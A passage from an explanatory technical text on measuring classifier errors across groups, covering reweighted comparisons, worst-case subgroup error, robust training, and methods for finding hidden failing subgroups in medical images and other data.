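The best possible model doesn't guarantee equal errors before the adjustment in any of these four cases. If the model uses group membership and gives the right probability for every person, comparing people with the same predicted probability removes the gap in all of them.

#### Reweighted comparisons

To make the comparison, Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole population so that its mix of cases matches the group's. Each person's weight is proportional to the probability that someone with the same characteristics belongs to the group. The test statistic is

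T = group's error − reweighted population's error

In the tumour example, suppose the two groups have equal numbers of tumours. Three quarters of the small tumours and one third of the large ones belong to the second group, so small tumours get a weight of 3/4 and large ones a weight of 1/3. After reweighting, 60% of the population's tumours are small and the population's error is 26%, the same as the second group's, so T = 0.

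Now suppose the classifier misses 50% of small tumours in the second group instead of 40%, which raises that group's error to 32%. The first group, reweighted to the same mix, would have an error of 26%, so the real difference is six points. But T is only 1.5 points, because the second group makes up most of the reweighted population. When one group is large, a direct comparison of the two is easier to interpret.

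Pfohl and colleagues tested the method on simulated data for each type of difference. For models that weren't given group membership, matching the inputs removed the gap in average loss only under covariate shift or when the inputs almost revealed the group. Matching the correct class removed the gap only under label shift. They also compared racial and ethnic groups in US census data, predicting who earns more than $50,000 and who has public health insurance. Differences in the inputs explained more of the performance gaps for income than for insurance. For insurance, adding race and ethnicity to the inputs improved predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that the relationship between the other inputs and insurance coverage differs between groups.

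A result of T = 0 does not mean the model is free of fault. Pfohl and colleagues point out that, under covariate shift, even a very poor model passes the test if it doesn't use group membership and the tester matches the inputs. In the tumour example, a better model might miss only 10% of small tumours instead of 40%. The present model would then be failing on small tumours in both groups, with most of the harm in the second, but T would still be zero.

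The test is also uninformative when the groups don't overlap, meaning that the inputs reveal which group each person belongs to. Everyone outside the group then gets a weight of zero, so the method compares the group with itself and T is zero whatever the model does.

The result also depends on which characteristics are matched. If a hospital's older scanner makes tumours harder to see, matching on image quality removes the measured gap between hospitals, but patients at that hospital still have more missed tumours. Pfohl and colleagues recommend choosing the characteristics from knowledge of how the data arose, and reporting the ordinary group errors as well. Reweighting can also mislead if the test data are unrepresentative, for example if a hospital recorded only the severe cases in one group.

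### The order of the checks

A tester can sensibly rule out chance first, because calculating the confidence limits requires no new data. Checking the labels comes next, since wrong labels distort the other two checks. For example, the tester could mistake error caused by wrong labels for unavoidable error.

| Check | What to do | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Compute confidence limits for the class | None beyond the test results |
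| Wrong labels | Relabel a random sample of the class without showing annotators the old label or the classifier's answer | About 50 examples for a margin of 10 points if 15% of labels are wrong, or 200 for a margin of 5 |
| Mix of cases | Compare errors on similar cases | A record of the relevant characteristics, and similar cases from other groups |
| Unavoidable error | Look for a better classifier, or get two independent labels per example | New training data and separate test data, or a second set of labels |

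Checking only the classifier's apparent mistakes is cheaper, but it misses images whose wrong label the classifier repeats. Relabelling one class is usually affordable. Luccioni and Rolnick paid nearly $10,000 to have experts check 13,450 images, often with several opinions per image. At that rate, a class of 50 images costs about $37.

Checking a whole data set takes more work, but a tester can reduce it by choosing which labels to check. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, studied 33,403 labels on wildlife records from Kenya. Estimating the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points, with a standard guarantee, took 4,154 random checks. Their method, which favours large sets of records whose labels look uncertain, typically took 603. The method estimates the overall share of wrong labels, so a tester who suspects one class still needs a sample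 from that class.

Comparing similar cases usually needs no new labels, but reweighting the existing ones makes the estimate less precise. In the tumour example, matching the second group's mix means giving each small tumour in the first group a weight of 3 and each large one a weight of 0.5. An estimate from 1,000 tumours in the first group is then about as precise as one from 500 unweighted tumours. The loss of precision is greater when the groups overlap less.

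The search for a better classifier comes last because it usually takes the most work. A large improvement takes few test examples to detect. Suppose a new classifier corrects 12% of the answers in group B and spoils 2%, removing all ten points of excess error. About 60 test examples then give an even chance of a statistically significant difference. If it corrects 4% and spoils 2% in group A, removing that group's two points of excess error, the same chance requires about 600. The new classifier also needs training examples from the group, and a rare group may have too few to show whether a better classifier is possible.

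## Worst-case error over all groups of a given size

Every measure of worst-group error described so far needs a list of groups, but testers may not agree on one or know which groups matter. They could instead agree only on a minimum group size, as a share of the population, and find the highest error on any group at least that large, though the result depends on what counts as a group.

### When any set of people counts

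Suppose that any set of people with a share of at least α counts as a group. If the average error is at least α, some group of share α consists entirely of mistakes and has an error of 100%. If the average error is smaller, the worst group contains all the mistakes and enough correctly classified people to reach the minimum size. Its error is then the average error divided by α, which gives

**worst error over all groups of share α or more = the smaller of 1 and average error / α**

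The first section gave the same expression as an upper limit on class error, and here some group always reaches that limit. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove this formula in *Boosted CVaR Classification* and point out that, as a result, the classifier with the lowest average error also has the lowest worst-case error. Classifiers with different average errors can tie on worst-case error, but their ranking never reverses.

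In the tornado example, the error on each forecaster's worst 5% of occasions is 68% for Finley and 36% for the forecaster who always says "no tornado", so the one who misses every tornado still ranks first. On the worst 1% of occasions, both have an error of 100%. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (2024) notes that the measure is constant when every available classifier has an average error above α, so it can't help choose between them.

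Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) similarly argue in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* that anyone could accuse an imperfect classifier of being unfair to the people it misclassifies, if those people count as a group.

Zhai and colleagues avoid the collapse with a classifier that answers partly at random. In their example, five models each have an error of 10%, and at least four of the five are right on every example. Picking one model at random for each example keeps the chance of a mistake on any example to at most 20%, so the expected error on the worst 10% is 20%, instead of the 100% for any one model. This spreads the same expected number of mistakes over more examples. A majority vote would do better here, because it would make no mistakes.

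### The same collapse in robust training

Robust training is meant to keep the error low even if the population changes. An imagined adversary reweights the examples to raise the error, within a limit on how far the new distribution can be from the old one. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) studied this approach with the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. They proved that, for a common family of limits, the error after reweighting ranks classifiers in the same order as the average error, as long as the reweighted error is below 100%.

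All mistakes have the same loss, so the adversary gains nothing by weighting some more than others. Its best strategy is to raise the weight of every mistake equally, so the adversarial error depends only on how many mistakes there are. With the limit that Hu and colleagues used in their experiments, a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.5, an average error of 10% always becomes an adversarial error of about 50%, and 5% becomes about 38%.

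Developers usually train with a smoother loss, but Hu and colleagues found that this doesn't solve the problem. With such a loss, robust training on two-class tasks amounts to ordinary training with a steeper loss, which makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers. They propose letting the adversary change only the shares of specified groups, so that every example in a group gets the same weight. The table shows the results on Adult, the census data described earlier, with the two income classes as the groups.

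| Training method | Average error | Worst error over the allowed changes in class shares |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3% | 30.4% |
| Robust to any reweighting | 15.4% | 30.4% |
| Robust to changes in class shares | 18.7% | 19.1% |

When the groups were classes, the restricted method had a lower worst-class error than ordinary training on seven of eight data sets. The method still requires someone to list the groups.

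### Groups defined by chosen attributes

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, need only a choice of attributes, Z, such as age, or age, sex and postcode together. For each value of Z, μ(Z) is the mean loss among people with that value, which is their error rate if the loss is zero-one. A group can contain any fraction of the people with a given value of Z, but they must be selected at random from those people, so a group can't be built by picking out the people the model gets wrong.

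The worst-case error W(α) is the highest error of any such group with a share of at least α. To find it, a tester sorts people by μ(Z) and takes them from the top until the group has share α. W(α) is the mean of μ(Z) over those people. Finance uses the same tail average, under the name conditional value-at-risk, for the mean loss in the worst outcomes of an investment. It also has a formula that avoids sorting:

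W(α) = minimum over η of [ η + mean of max(μ(Z) − η, 0) / α ]

The minimum occurs when η is the error at the cut-off, the point where the group reaches share α.

Suppose Z is age, in four bands. From youngest to oldest, their shares are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and their errors are 2%, 4%, 10% and 30%. The average error is 0.8% + 1.2% + 2% + 3% = 7%. The worst 10% of people are the oldest band, with an error of 30%. The worst 20% are the oldest band and half of the next-oldest, with an error of (30% + 10%) / 2 = 20%. The formula gives the same result. The cut-off is 10%, and only the oldest band exceeds it, by 20 points, so the error is 10% + 0.1 × 20% / 0.2 = 20%.

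| Minimum share α | Worst error, groups defined by age | Worst error, any set of people |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7% | 7% |
| 50% | 11.6% | 14% |
| 20% | 20% | 35% |
| 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 5% | 30% | 100% |

Ranking classifiers by worst-case error can reverse their ranking by average error. A second classifier with an error of 8% in every age band has a higher average error than the first, but its worst-case error is 8% at every group size. If any set of people counted as a group, the second classifier's error on its worst 10% of people would be 80%, and it would rank below the first.

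As α falls from 100%, W(α) rises from the average error to the largest error of any age band. If Z is the class and all classes are equally common, the mean error over the worst few classes is a special case of W(α).

W(α) is an upper limit on the error of every group of share α or more that is defined by Z, including groups nobody thought to list. It does not limit the error of groups defined by something else. In the example, all the mistakes in the oldest band could fall on people with dementia who make up 3% of the population, and their error would be 100%. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) notes that in training, likewise, controlling the worst error over known groups gives no direct control over a group that the developer left out.

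### Estimating the worst-case error

A tester can count the mistakes in each of four age bands. But with dozens of attributes, hardly any two people have the same value of Z, so the tester has to estimate μ(Z) from one result per person. In Li and colleagues' method, the tester splits the test data in half and trains a regression model on the first half to predict the loss from Z. The model then predicts the loss for everyone in the second half, and the mean of the highest share α of these predictions is a first estimate of W(α).

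The two stages need separate data because a flexible regression model could memorise the classifier's errors on the people in the first half. An estimate from that half would then again equal the average error divided by α.

The first estimate also contains the regression model's own errors. Such a model tends to smooth out extremes, so it might predict an error of 24% for the oldest band when the true figure is 30%. Li and colleagues therefore add the mean difference between actual and predicted loss among the selected people in the second half. If those people have an actual error of 30%, this correction adds 6 points and the estimate becomes 30%.

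The predictions cancel in this calculation, so the corrected estimate is essentially the actual error of the selected people, and the regression model only determines who is selected. If it selects some of the wrong people, the estimate is too low on average, because no group of that size has a higher true error than the worst one. This bias is usually small because people near the cut-off have similar errors. The plug-in estimate of worst-class error is instead too high on average.

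The tester then swaps the two halves, repeats the process and averages the results. Li and colleagues prove that the usual confidence intervals are valid for large test sets even when the regression model learns fairly slowly. The proof assumes, among other things, that μ(Z) varies continuously around the cut-off.

Subbaswamy and Adams (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, had proposed a similar corrected estimate. Li and colleagues argue that the proof for that estimate is wrong because it treats the cut-off as a separate quantity to estimate. The practical difference is probably small, because the formula for W(α) is flat near its minimum, so a slightly wrong cut-off hardly changes the result.

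Estimating worst-case error takes more data when the groups are smaller. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) shows that, in the worst case, estimating the average over the worst fraction α of examples takes about 1/α times as many examples as estimating the overall mean to the same precision. For the worst 5%, it takes about 20 times as many.

### The smallest group with an acceptable error

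A tester may find it easier to set a maximum acceptable error than a group size. For this case, Li and colleagues report the smallest α at which W(α) doesn't exceed the maximum, and call it a certificate of robustness. In the age example, a maximum of 20% gives a certificate of α = 20%, which means that every group defined by age that makes up at least a fifth of the population has an error of 20% or less. A maximum of 15% gives a certificate of about 35%. A smaller certificate is better because it covers smaller groups.

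If any set of people counted as a group, the certificate would be the average error divided by the maximum acceptable error, here 7% / 20% = 35%, so it would again add no information beyond the average error.

The certificate is an estimate, which Li and colleagues prove is close to the true value unless that value is very small. Their guarantee weakens as the groups shrink.

### A test on satellite images

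Li and colleagues tested whether using the measure to pick a model would find one that did well on future data. They compared four models that sorted satellite images into 62 types of land use, such as airport or farm. The comparison used images taken up to 2013, and they then checked the models on images from 2016 to 2018. Three of the models had first been trained on ImageNet. The fourth was a mixture of two versions of CLIP, one of them further trained on satellite images.

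All four models had an error of about 40% on the earlier images. Selecting by average loss would have picked one of the ImageNet models, which had the highest error on the later images, 49%. The CLIP mixture had the lowest tail loss on the earlier images and the lowest error on the later ones, 44%. On later images from Africa, its error was 62%, compared with 67% to 69% for the others.

Li and colleagues also compared two weaker ImageNet models with CLIP mixtures of about the same accuracy.

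| Model | Error, earlier images | Average loss, earlier images | Loss on the worst 10%, earlier images | Error, later images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP mixture 1 | 53% | 2.84 | 3.47 | 55% |
| ResNet-18 | 52% | 2.84 | 5.05 | 60% |
| CLIP mixture 2 | 49% | 3.07 | 3.54 | 52% |
| VGG-11 | 49% | 3.06 | 6.07 | 55% |

In both pairs, the two models look the same on average but differ in tail loss, and the one with the lower tail loss does better later.

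These figures are cross-entropy losses, not errors, so they also depend on how confident a model is. In the main comparison, Li and colleagues changed the CLIP mixture's confidence to raise its average loss from 1.6 to 2.78, matching the worst of the other models. The near-equal losses in the table suggest that they made the same adjustment there. The adjustment doesn't change which class a model predicts, but it can greatly change the tail loss.

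A model that gives all 62 classes equal probability has a loss of ln 62, or 4.13, on every image. Both CLIP mixtures have a tail loss below that, and both ImageNet models are above it. This pattern is expected if the adjustment made CLIP less confident while the other models remained confident in their mistakes, so part of the difference in tail loss may reflect confidence. The experiment doesn't show that the worst-case error, calculated with the zero-one loss, would have selected the same models. Li and colleagues leave the zero-one loss to later work.

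### A test on hospital patients

In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. They used 60,998 hospital stays and chose 91 characteristics as Z, including more than 80 illnesses, age, sex and the circumstances of admission. They measured performance by the AUC, which shows how well a model ranks patients by risk.

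The AUC was 0.986 over all patients and 0.919 on the worst 5%. The researchers set the minimum acceptable AUC at 0.944, which was the AUC of a simpler model, and the AUC fell below this minimum when the worst group was about 10% of patients or smaller. The researchers selected the worst patients by expected loss, so another group of the same size could have had a lower AUC.

The curve shows that a failing group exists, but not who is in it. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore used a second method to find simple rules that describe the worst 10%. This method produced 13 overlapping groups with an AUC below the minimum. The lowest AUC was 0.81, for 562 patients with anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease. Nine of the 13 descriptions combine two characteristics, so a tester who checked one characteristic at a time would have missed those nine groups.

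### Choosing the attributes and the size

By the earlier splitting argument, adding an attribute to Z never lowers W(α). In the satellite test, adding the correct class to Z sharply raised every model's tail loss. If Z identifies each person uniquely, every μ(Z) is 0 or 1, and W(α) is just the average error divided by α. Z therefore has to be coarse enough that the classifier classifies some people with the same value of Z correctly and others incorrectly.

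The measure can miss the failing group if it uses too few attributes. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), a study of medical images, suggests that recorded attributes such as age and sex often fail to capture what makes a model perform badly. Technical attributes can matter more, and *meval* (2025), a toolbox for testing medical imaging models, lists particular recording devices, scanner field strengths and protocols as examples.

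To choose the group size α, Li and colleagues suggest starting from the smallest group the tester already wants to protect. In a data set of 4,788 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner, they wanted good dose predictions for patients of every race aged 50 or over. The smallest of these groups made up 5% of the patients, so they chose α = 5%. The model's loss on the worst 5% was up to six times its average loss.

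The amount of test data also limits how small α can be. With 5,000 test examples, the estimate depends on about 250 of them if α is 5% but only 50 if α is 1%, which more than doubles the margin of error. Plotting the worst-case error for several group sizes, as in the curve for hospital patients, avoids committing to a single value.

A tester who also cares about people outside the worst group can average W(α) over several sizes. In the age example, the equal-weight average of the errors for the worst 10% and the whole population is (30% + 7%) / 2 = 18.5%. Unlike worst-group error, this average rises if the classifier gets worse for the younger bands.

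### Why finding the worst group can be hard

Another approach is to search only groups with a simple description, such as "women over 60 who live alone". Kearns and colleagues show that checking one attribute at a time can miss a failing group. Their example is a classifier that accepts only black men and white women, in a population split equally by race and gender. If everyone should be accepted, the error is 50% for each of men, women, black people and white people, but 100% for black women and for white men.

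The number of groups grows quickly with the number of attributes. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, a description can require, exclude or ignore each one, which gives 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, groups. Computing time is a bigger obstacle than the amount of data, because the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the number of attributes.

Kearns and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, finding a group with an unusual false-positive rate (the error rate on the negative class) is as hard as predicting the classifier's decisions from the attributes. Suppose the rate is 50% overall and 80% in a group that makes up 20% of the negative class. A rule that predicts mistakes inside the group and correct decisions outside it is then right for 62% of that class, compared with 50% for guessing. Conversely, a rule that beats guessing can be used to find a group with an unusual rate.

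Under standard assumptions, no efficient method can always learn such rules, even simple ones such as a list of required attributes or a weighted sum above a threshold. The proof relies on specially constructed data, but *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) shows that the search is still hard for weighted sums when the attributes follow independent bell curves. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, extend this to groups whose boundary passes through the centre of the data. They assume that solving linear equations with small random errors, a problem widely used in cryptography, is as hard as most researchers believe. Each of these groups contains exactly half of the population, so the search can be hard even when no group is rare.

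These results concern the hardest cases. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression to search for unfair groups in a data set on crime in US communities, with 18 protected attributes, and found that it worked well in practice. When there are few attributes, a tester can also check every group. Subbaswamy and colleagues checked all 34,716 groups defined by at most two of the characteristics they considered. They found 748 failing groups, including all 13 that their own method had found. In 50 simulated tests with one planted failing group, the full search found the group 95% of the time and their method found it 83% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The full search became much slower as the number of attributes grew.

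Li and colleagues' method doesn't search through groups, but it still has the same difficulty. If the mistakes follow a pattern that the regression model can't learn, the model selects people more or less at random and the estimate of W(α) stays near the average error. A low estimate is therefore weaker evidence that W(α) is low than a high estimate is that W(α) is high. The only upper limit on W(α) that holds no matter how badly the regression model does is the average error divided by α.

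## Finding failing groups that nobody labelled

The tail average in the previous section requires recorded attributes, such as age or earlier diagnoses. Many image collections include few such attributes, and the one that matters may be missing. A class can then contain a hidden subgroup, a distinct part with no label of its own, on which the classifier fails without anyone noticing. Several methods search for such subgroups, but a group they find may look bad only by chance or because of how the method forms its groups, so a tester has to check it separately.

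### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) named this problem "hidden stratification" in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Their main example is a network trained to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in a public dataset of chest X-rays. Doctors usually treat the condition by inserting a drain, which shows up clearly on an X-ray. An untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, but a patient with a drain is at little further risk, so the network would be most useful for patients without one.

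The collection's labels don't record drains. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain, and then labelled the drains in the test set.

| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Cases missed at a threshold that wrongly flags half of the other patients |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 6% |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 1% |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 15% |

About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflects those cases. The drain is a shortcut feature because it usually accompanies the diagnosis, but it is missing in the patients who most need a diagnosis. Precision was also higher for images with a drain (90%) than for those without (60%). Some of that difference is expected, because pneumothorax is presumably more common among patients with drains.

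The published AUCs are slightly inconsistent. If all three were calculated with the same patients without pneumothorax, the overall AUC would be the weighted mean of the other two, or about 0.91 instead of 0.87. The comparison groups probably differed somewhat, though this is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 0.94 and 0.77.

### Labels, audits and clusters

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to measure hidden stratification. In schema completion, experts list the subgroups in advance and label them in the test data. In error auditing, an expert looks for patterns in the mistakes, as the radiologist did with the drains. In algorithmic measurement, a program finds candidate groups, usually by clustering similar examples.

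Schema completion gives the clearest figures. On X-rays of broken hips, a network missed 1.9% of fractures overall but 10% of the 38 subtle ones. In a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", the AUC was 0.98 for metal implants and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Metal made up 11% of the abnormal cases and joint disease 43%, so the subgroup with the worst results was also the largest. Wrong labels may partly explain the lower AUC for joint disease, because the original labels marked only 60% of those cases as abnormal.

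To check whether such differences were due to chance, the researchers trained a network on small photographs labelled only with 20 broad classes. Each class contained five kinds of object. The network's accuracy on the worst kind could be more than 30 percentage points below its accuracy on the whole class. When the researchers assigned the photographs to the five kinds at random, the variance in accuracy between kinds fell by 66% on average, so most of the variation was not due to chance.

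Schema completion takes a lot of expert time and finds only the subgroups the experts think of. An audit can find unexpected ones, but an auditor may overlook a rare subgroup or not recognise the pattern. Clustering needs less expert time but doesn't always work. On the chest X-rays, drains appeared in 84% of the cases in a low-error cluster and 17% of those in a high-error cluster. On the bone and joint X-rays, clustering failed to separate the known subgroups.

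### Clustering a network's features

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, developed a more elaborate clustering method called GEORGE. It has four steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the known classes.
2. For each example, take the features that the network computes just before its last layer, and compress them to a few dimensions.
3. Cluster the examples of each class separately. The method chooses the number of clusters automatically and splits large clusters further to find small groups inside them.
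4. Treat each cluster as a group and measure its error.

The method relies on the fact that the network's answer depends only on its features, so two subgroups of a class with the same distribution of features would have the same error. If their errors differ greatly, their feature distributions must differ too, but a clustering program may still fail to separate them.

Sohoni and colleagues tested GEORGE on data sets where they knew the subgroups but hid them from the method. One data set contained handwritten digits in two classes, "below 5" and "5 or above", and they had removed 95% of the eights.

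| Ordinary training | Average error | Error on the worst cluster | True worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2.7% | 23.2% | 36.7% |
| CelebA | 4.3% | 40.9% | 58.9% |
| Digits with few eights | 1.8% | 7.7% | 6.1% |

On both Waterbirds and CelebA, the average error was below 5%, but the worst cluster's error was high enough to reveal a serious problem. It was still lower than the true worst group's error. On Waterbirds, this was mostly because of how the researchers weighted the test images, and without the weighting the two errors were within two points of each other. On CelebA, the clusters were too mixed. One cluster typically contained about 90% of the blond men in the training set, but they made up only about 13% of its members, and the members that the network classifies well lowered the cluster's error.

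The choice of features for clustering also matters. When the researchers clustered CelebA images using the network's own features and retrained it to reduce the error on its worst cluster, the true worst-group error fell to 47.6%. Using features from a network trained on a much larger image collection lowered it to 14.0%, about the same as training with the true group labels. On Waterbirds, the network's own features worked better.

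Clusters can also reveal subgroups the researchers did not have in mind. In a collection of skin photographs, about half of the benign images show a coloured patch, which makes them easy to classify. In 60% of runs, GEORGE split the benign images without a patch into two clusters. Doctors had needed a biopsy to diagnose 77% of the cases in one cluster and fewer than 7% in the other.

### Discovered groups in chest X-rays

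Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tested clustering on 223,228 chest X-rays with unusually detailed patient records. They trained a network on 80% of the images to recognise cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. They formed 15 groups using another 10%, then assigned the remaining 22,281 images, held out for testing, to those groups.

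The clustering method is a simplified version of an earlier program called Domino. It groups images by their CLIP features and the network's predictions, while Domino also uses the correct labels. Because the simplified version doesn't use labels, a hospital can assign new patients to a group before diagnosing them, and the method can't group images simply because the network got them wrong.

| Range over groups | 15 discovered groups | 17 groups from patient records |
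|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61% to 92% | 80% to 94% |
| Sensitivity (recall on enlarged hearts) | 10% to 98% | 39% to 60% |

The network's performance differs much more between the discovered groups than between the groups from the records. But some of that difference arises because the discovered groups were formed using the network's predictions. A group that contains only positive predictions has a sensitivity of 100% and an error of 100% on its healthy members, however good the network is.

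The group with the lowest accuracy comes close to this. The network recognised 98% of the group's enlarged hearts but only 2% of its healthy ones. Because the network called almost everyone in the group ill, its accuracy there is close to the share who were ill, 61%. Its overall results imply that roughly 58% of all its positive predictions are correct, so any collection of them would be expected to have about the same accuracy. The group's accuracy therefore isn't evidence that the network fails on a particular kind of patient. Bissoto and colleagues also found no recorded attribute that explained the group.

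A group with mostly negative predictions likewise tends to have low sensitivity. Significance tests don't solve this problem. After correcting for multiple comparisons, accuracy in 11 of the 15 groups differed significantly from accuracy in the rest of the test set. Chance is an unlikely explanation, but the differences could still come from the way the method forms its groups.

In the team's earlier paper, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, giving the predictions more weight relative to the image features widened the gaps between groups. The researchers chose a weight of 10 for chest X-rays and 50 for skin lesions, just below the point where the groups became much less coherent. One skin-lesion group had 721 benign and 17 malignant cases and an accuracy of 5%, so the network must have called nearly all of them malignant. A tester could set the weight to zero to see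 how much of the gap remains.

A test with planted subgroups gives better evidence for the method. The researchers added two marks to the X-rays, a bright vertical line and a hospital tag. Each mark appeared in 80% of ill patients' training images and 20% of other patients' images. The method separated all four combinations of the marks without any record of them. A tester who knew about only one mark would have missed much of the gap in accuracy. The researchers designed the marks to affect the network strongly, though, so real differences may be harder to find.

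The method also found a plausible failing group in real images. This group had the second-lowest accuracy and contained many patients with pacemakers. After retraining with this group as a target, balanced accuracy on pacemaker cases rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations, so chance could explain the improvement.

### Images on which better models do worse

A hidden subgroup can also affect which model a hospital should choose. Models that are more accurate on data like their training data are usually more accurate on data from elsewhere too. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that these models can be less accurate on a large part of the data from elsewhere.

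In their largest example, they trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to tell whether an image showed any abnormality. They then tested the models on 71,433 images from a fifth collection. Across the models, the correlation between accuracy on the first four collections and accuracy on the fifth was 0.86.

Their method, OODSelect, searches the new images for a subset with as low a correlation as possible. It gives each image a weight between 0 and 1, calculates each model's accuracy with those weights, and adjusts the weights step by step to minimize

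correlation + λ × (S − sum of the weights)²

S is the target number of images to select, and λ sets the penalty for selecting more or fewer. With S at 55,000, or 77% of the new images, the correlation was −0.60, so models that did better on the original data tended to do worse on the selected images.

This correlation describes the ranking of models, not their error rates. Suppose three models have errors of 20%, 15% and 10% at home. If their errors on a subset are 10.0%, 10.1% and 10.2%, the correlation is −1, although none of them does badly there. The correlation would be +1 if their errors on the subset were 90%, 85% and 80%, although all three would fail. A hospital can therefore use OODSelect to learn when not to choose a model by its accuracy at home, but it still has to measure the error on the subset.

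A search over so many possible subsets could find a negative correlation by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore selected the images with one set of models and calculated the correlation with another. The conclusion also held when the two sets of models had different types of architecture, though the strength of the correlation changed. Random subsets of images kept a strong positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the method was not just selecting difficult or mislabelled images. Rank correlation, which is less sensitive to a few unusual models, gave similar results.

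These checks use new models but the same images, so they don't show that the reversal would occur on new X-rays of the same kind. That kind is also hard to define, because the reported differences between the selected images and the full set, including patients' sex and race and how often medical devices were present, are modest. For example, one category of conditions affecting the lining of the lung appeared in 68% of the selected images and 61% of all images.

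The reversal may not apply to other kinds of model either. For vision-language models not trained specifically for the task, the correlation on the selected X-rays was 0.94. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence of robustness, because those models may have seen the public images during training. The reversed subset also varies in size between data sets. In PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it was at most 6% of the new images.

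### Weighting by predicted subgroup

Sometimes the training data have subgroup labels but the test data do not. *Correcting Performance Estimation Bias in Imbalanced Classification with Minority Subconcepts* (Maxson, Corizzo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure for this case, predicted-weighted balanced accuracy.

They give the example of a rare class in which 90% of the members belong to subgroup A and 10% to subgroup B. Recall is 0.95 on A and 0.10 on B. Recall on the whole class is

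0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.865

which hides the failure on B. If the two subgroups counted equally, it would be (0.95 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.525. With a recall of 0.95 on the common class, balanced accuracy would fall from 91% to 74%.

To count the subgroups equally, a tester needs to know which test examples belong to each. Maxson and colleagues train a second model to predict the subgroup. Each subgroup in the rare class has a weight inversely proportional to its size in the training data, and each test example in that class gets an average of these weights based on its predicted subgroup probabilities. If subgroup A has a weight of 1 and subgroup B has a weight of 9, an example with a 70% probability of A and a 30% probability of B gets a weight of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.4. Examples from the common class have a weight of 1. The measure is balanced accuracy, with each class's recall computed using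 these weights.

In tests on a large collection of data sets, ordinary balanced accuracy correlated more strongly with results for the largest subgroup (0.985) than with results for the smallest (0.789), a difference of 0.196. Using predicted weights reduced the difference to 0.129, and using true subgroup labels reduced it to 0.047.

The remaining bias could be serious if the second model makes the same mistakes as the classifier. Suppose the class in the example has 1,000 members and the classifier misses 90 of the 100 in subgroup B because they look like the common class. If the second model also mistakes those 90 for members of the common class, each gets a weight of 1 instead of 9. The weighted recall is then 0.875 instead of the correct 0.525, and is higher than the ordinary recall of 0.865.

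The measure is still an average, so it can also hide one failing subgroup among many. It rises when small subgroups are easier than large ones, which Maxson and colleagues observed in some of their medical and text data. A large difference between the weighted and unweighted figures is a reason to examine the subgroups separately, but a small difference doesn't rule out a failing subgroup.

### Confirming a discovered group

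To check a discovered group on new examples, a tester needs a description that a person can apply, and people often get this description wrong. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students sets of photographs in which a model often failed to detect an object, such as a train or a giraffe. The students described the kind of photograph that seemed to cause the failures. Some sets came from Domino or a similar program, PlaneSpot, and others were random selections of the model's mistakes.

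The researchers then looked for a wider sample of photographs that matched each description. They counted the description as correct if accuracy on that sample was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photographs of the object in general.

| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random mistakes | 35% |

Only Domino was significantly better than showing random mistakes. A description that fitted most of the photographs in a set was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted fewer. Three students described each set, and all three descriptions were equivalent for only 25% of the sets from the two programs.

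Methods that search for a model's mistakes can mislead people. Suppose a model misses 20 of 200 stop signs in snow, the same 10% as in other weather. A program that collects only those 20 photographs would make snow look like the cause, because it leaves out the 180 signs the model recognized. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) makes the same point and offers a method for finding all the examples that fit a description, so that a tester can measure the error on the whole group.

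In the chest X-ray study, for example, Bissoto and colleagues describe one group as men with a high body mass index (BMI). The network found only 10% of the enlarged hearts in this group, so they suggest that doctors should examine such patients themselves. But among all patients with a BMI above 40, the network found 47%, the same as in the whole test set. That larger group includes women, so it doesn't directly test the description, but it gives no sign that a high BMI alone causes the failure.

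#### Fresh data and correction for the search

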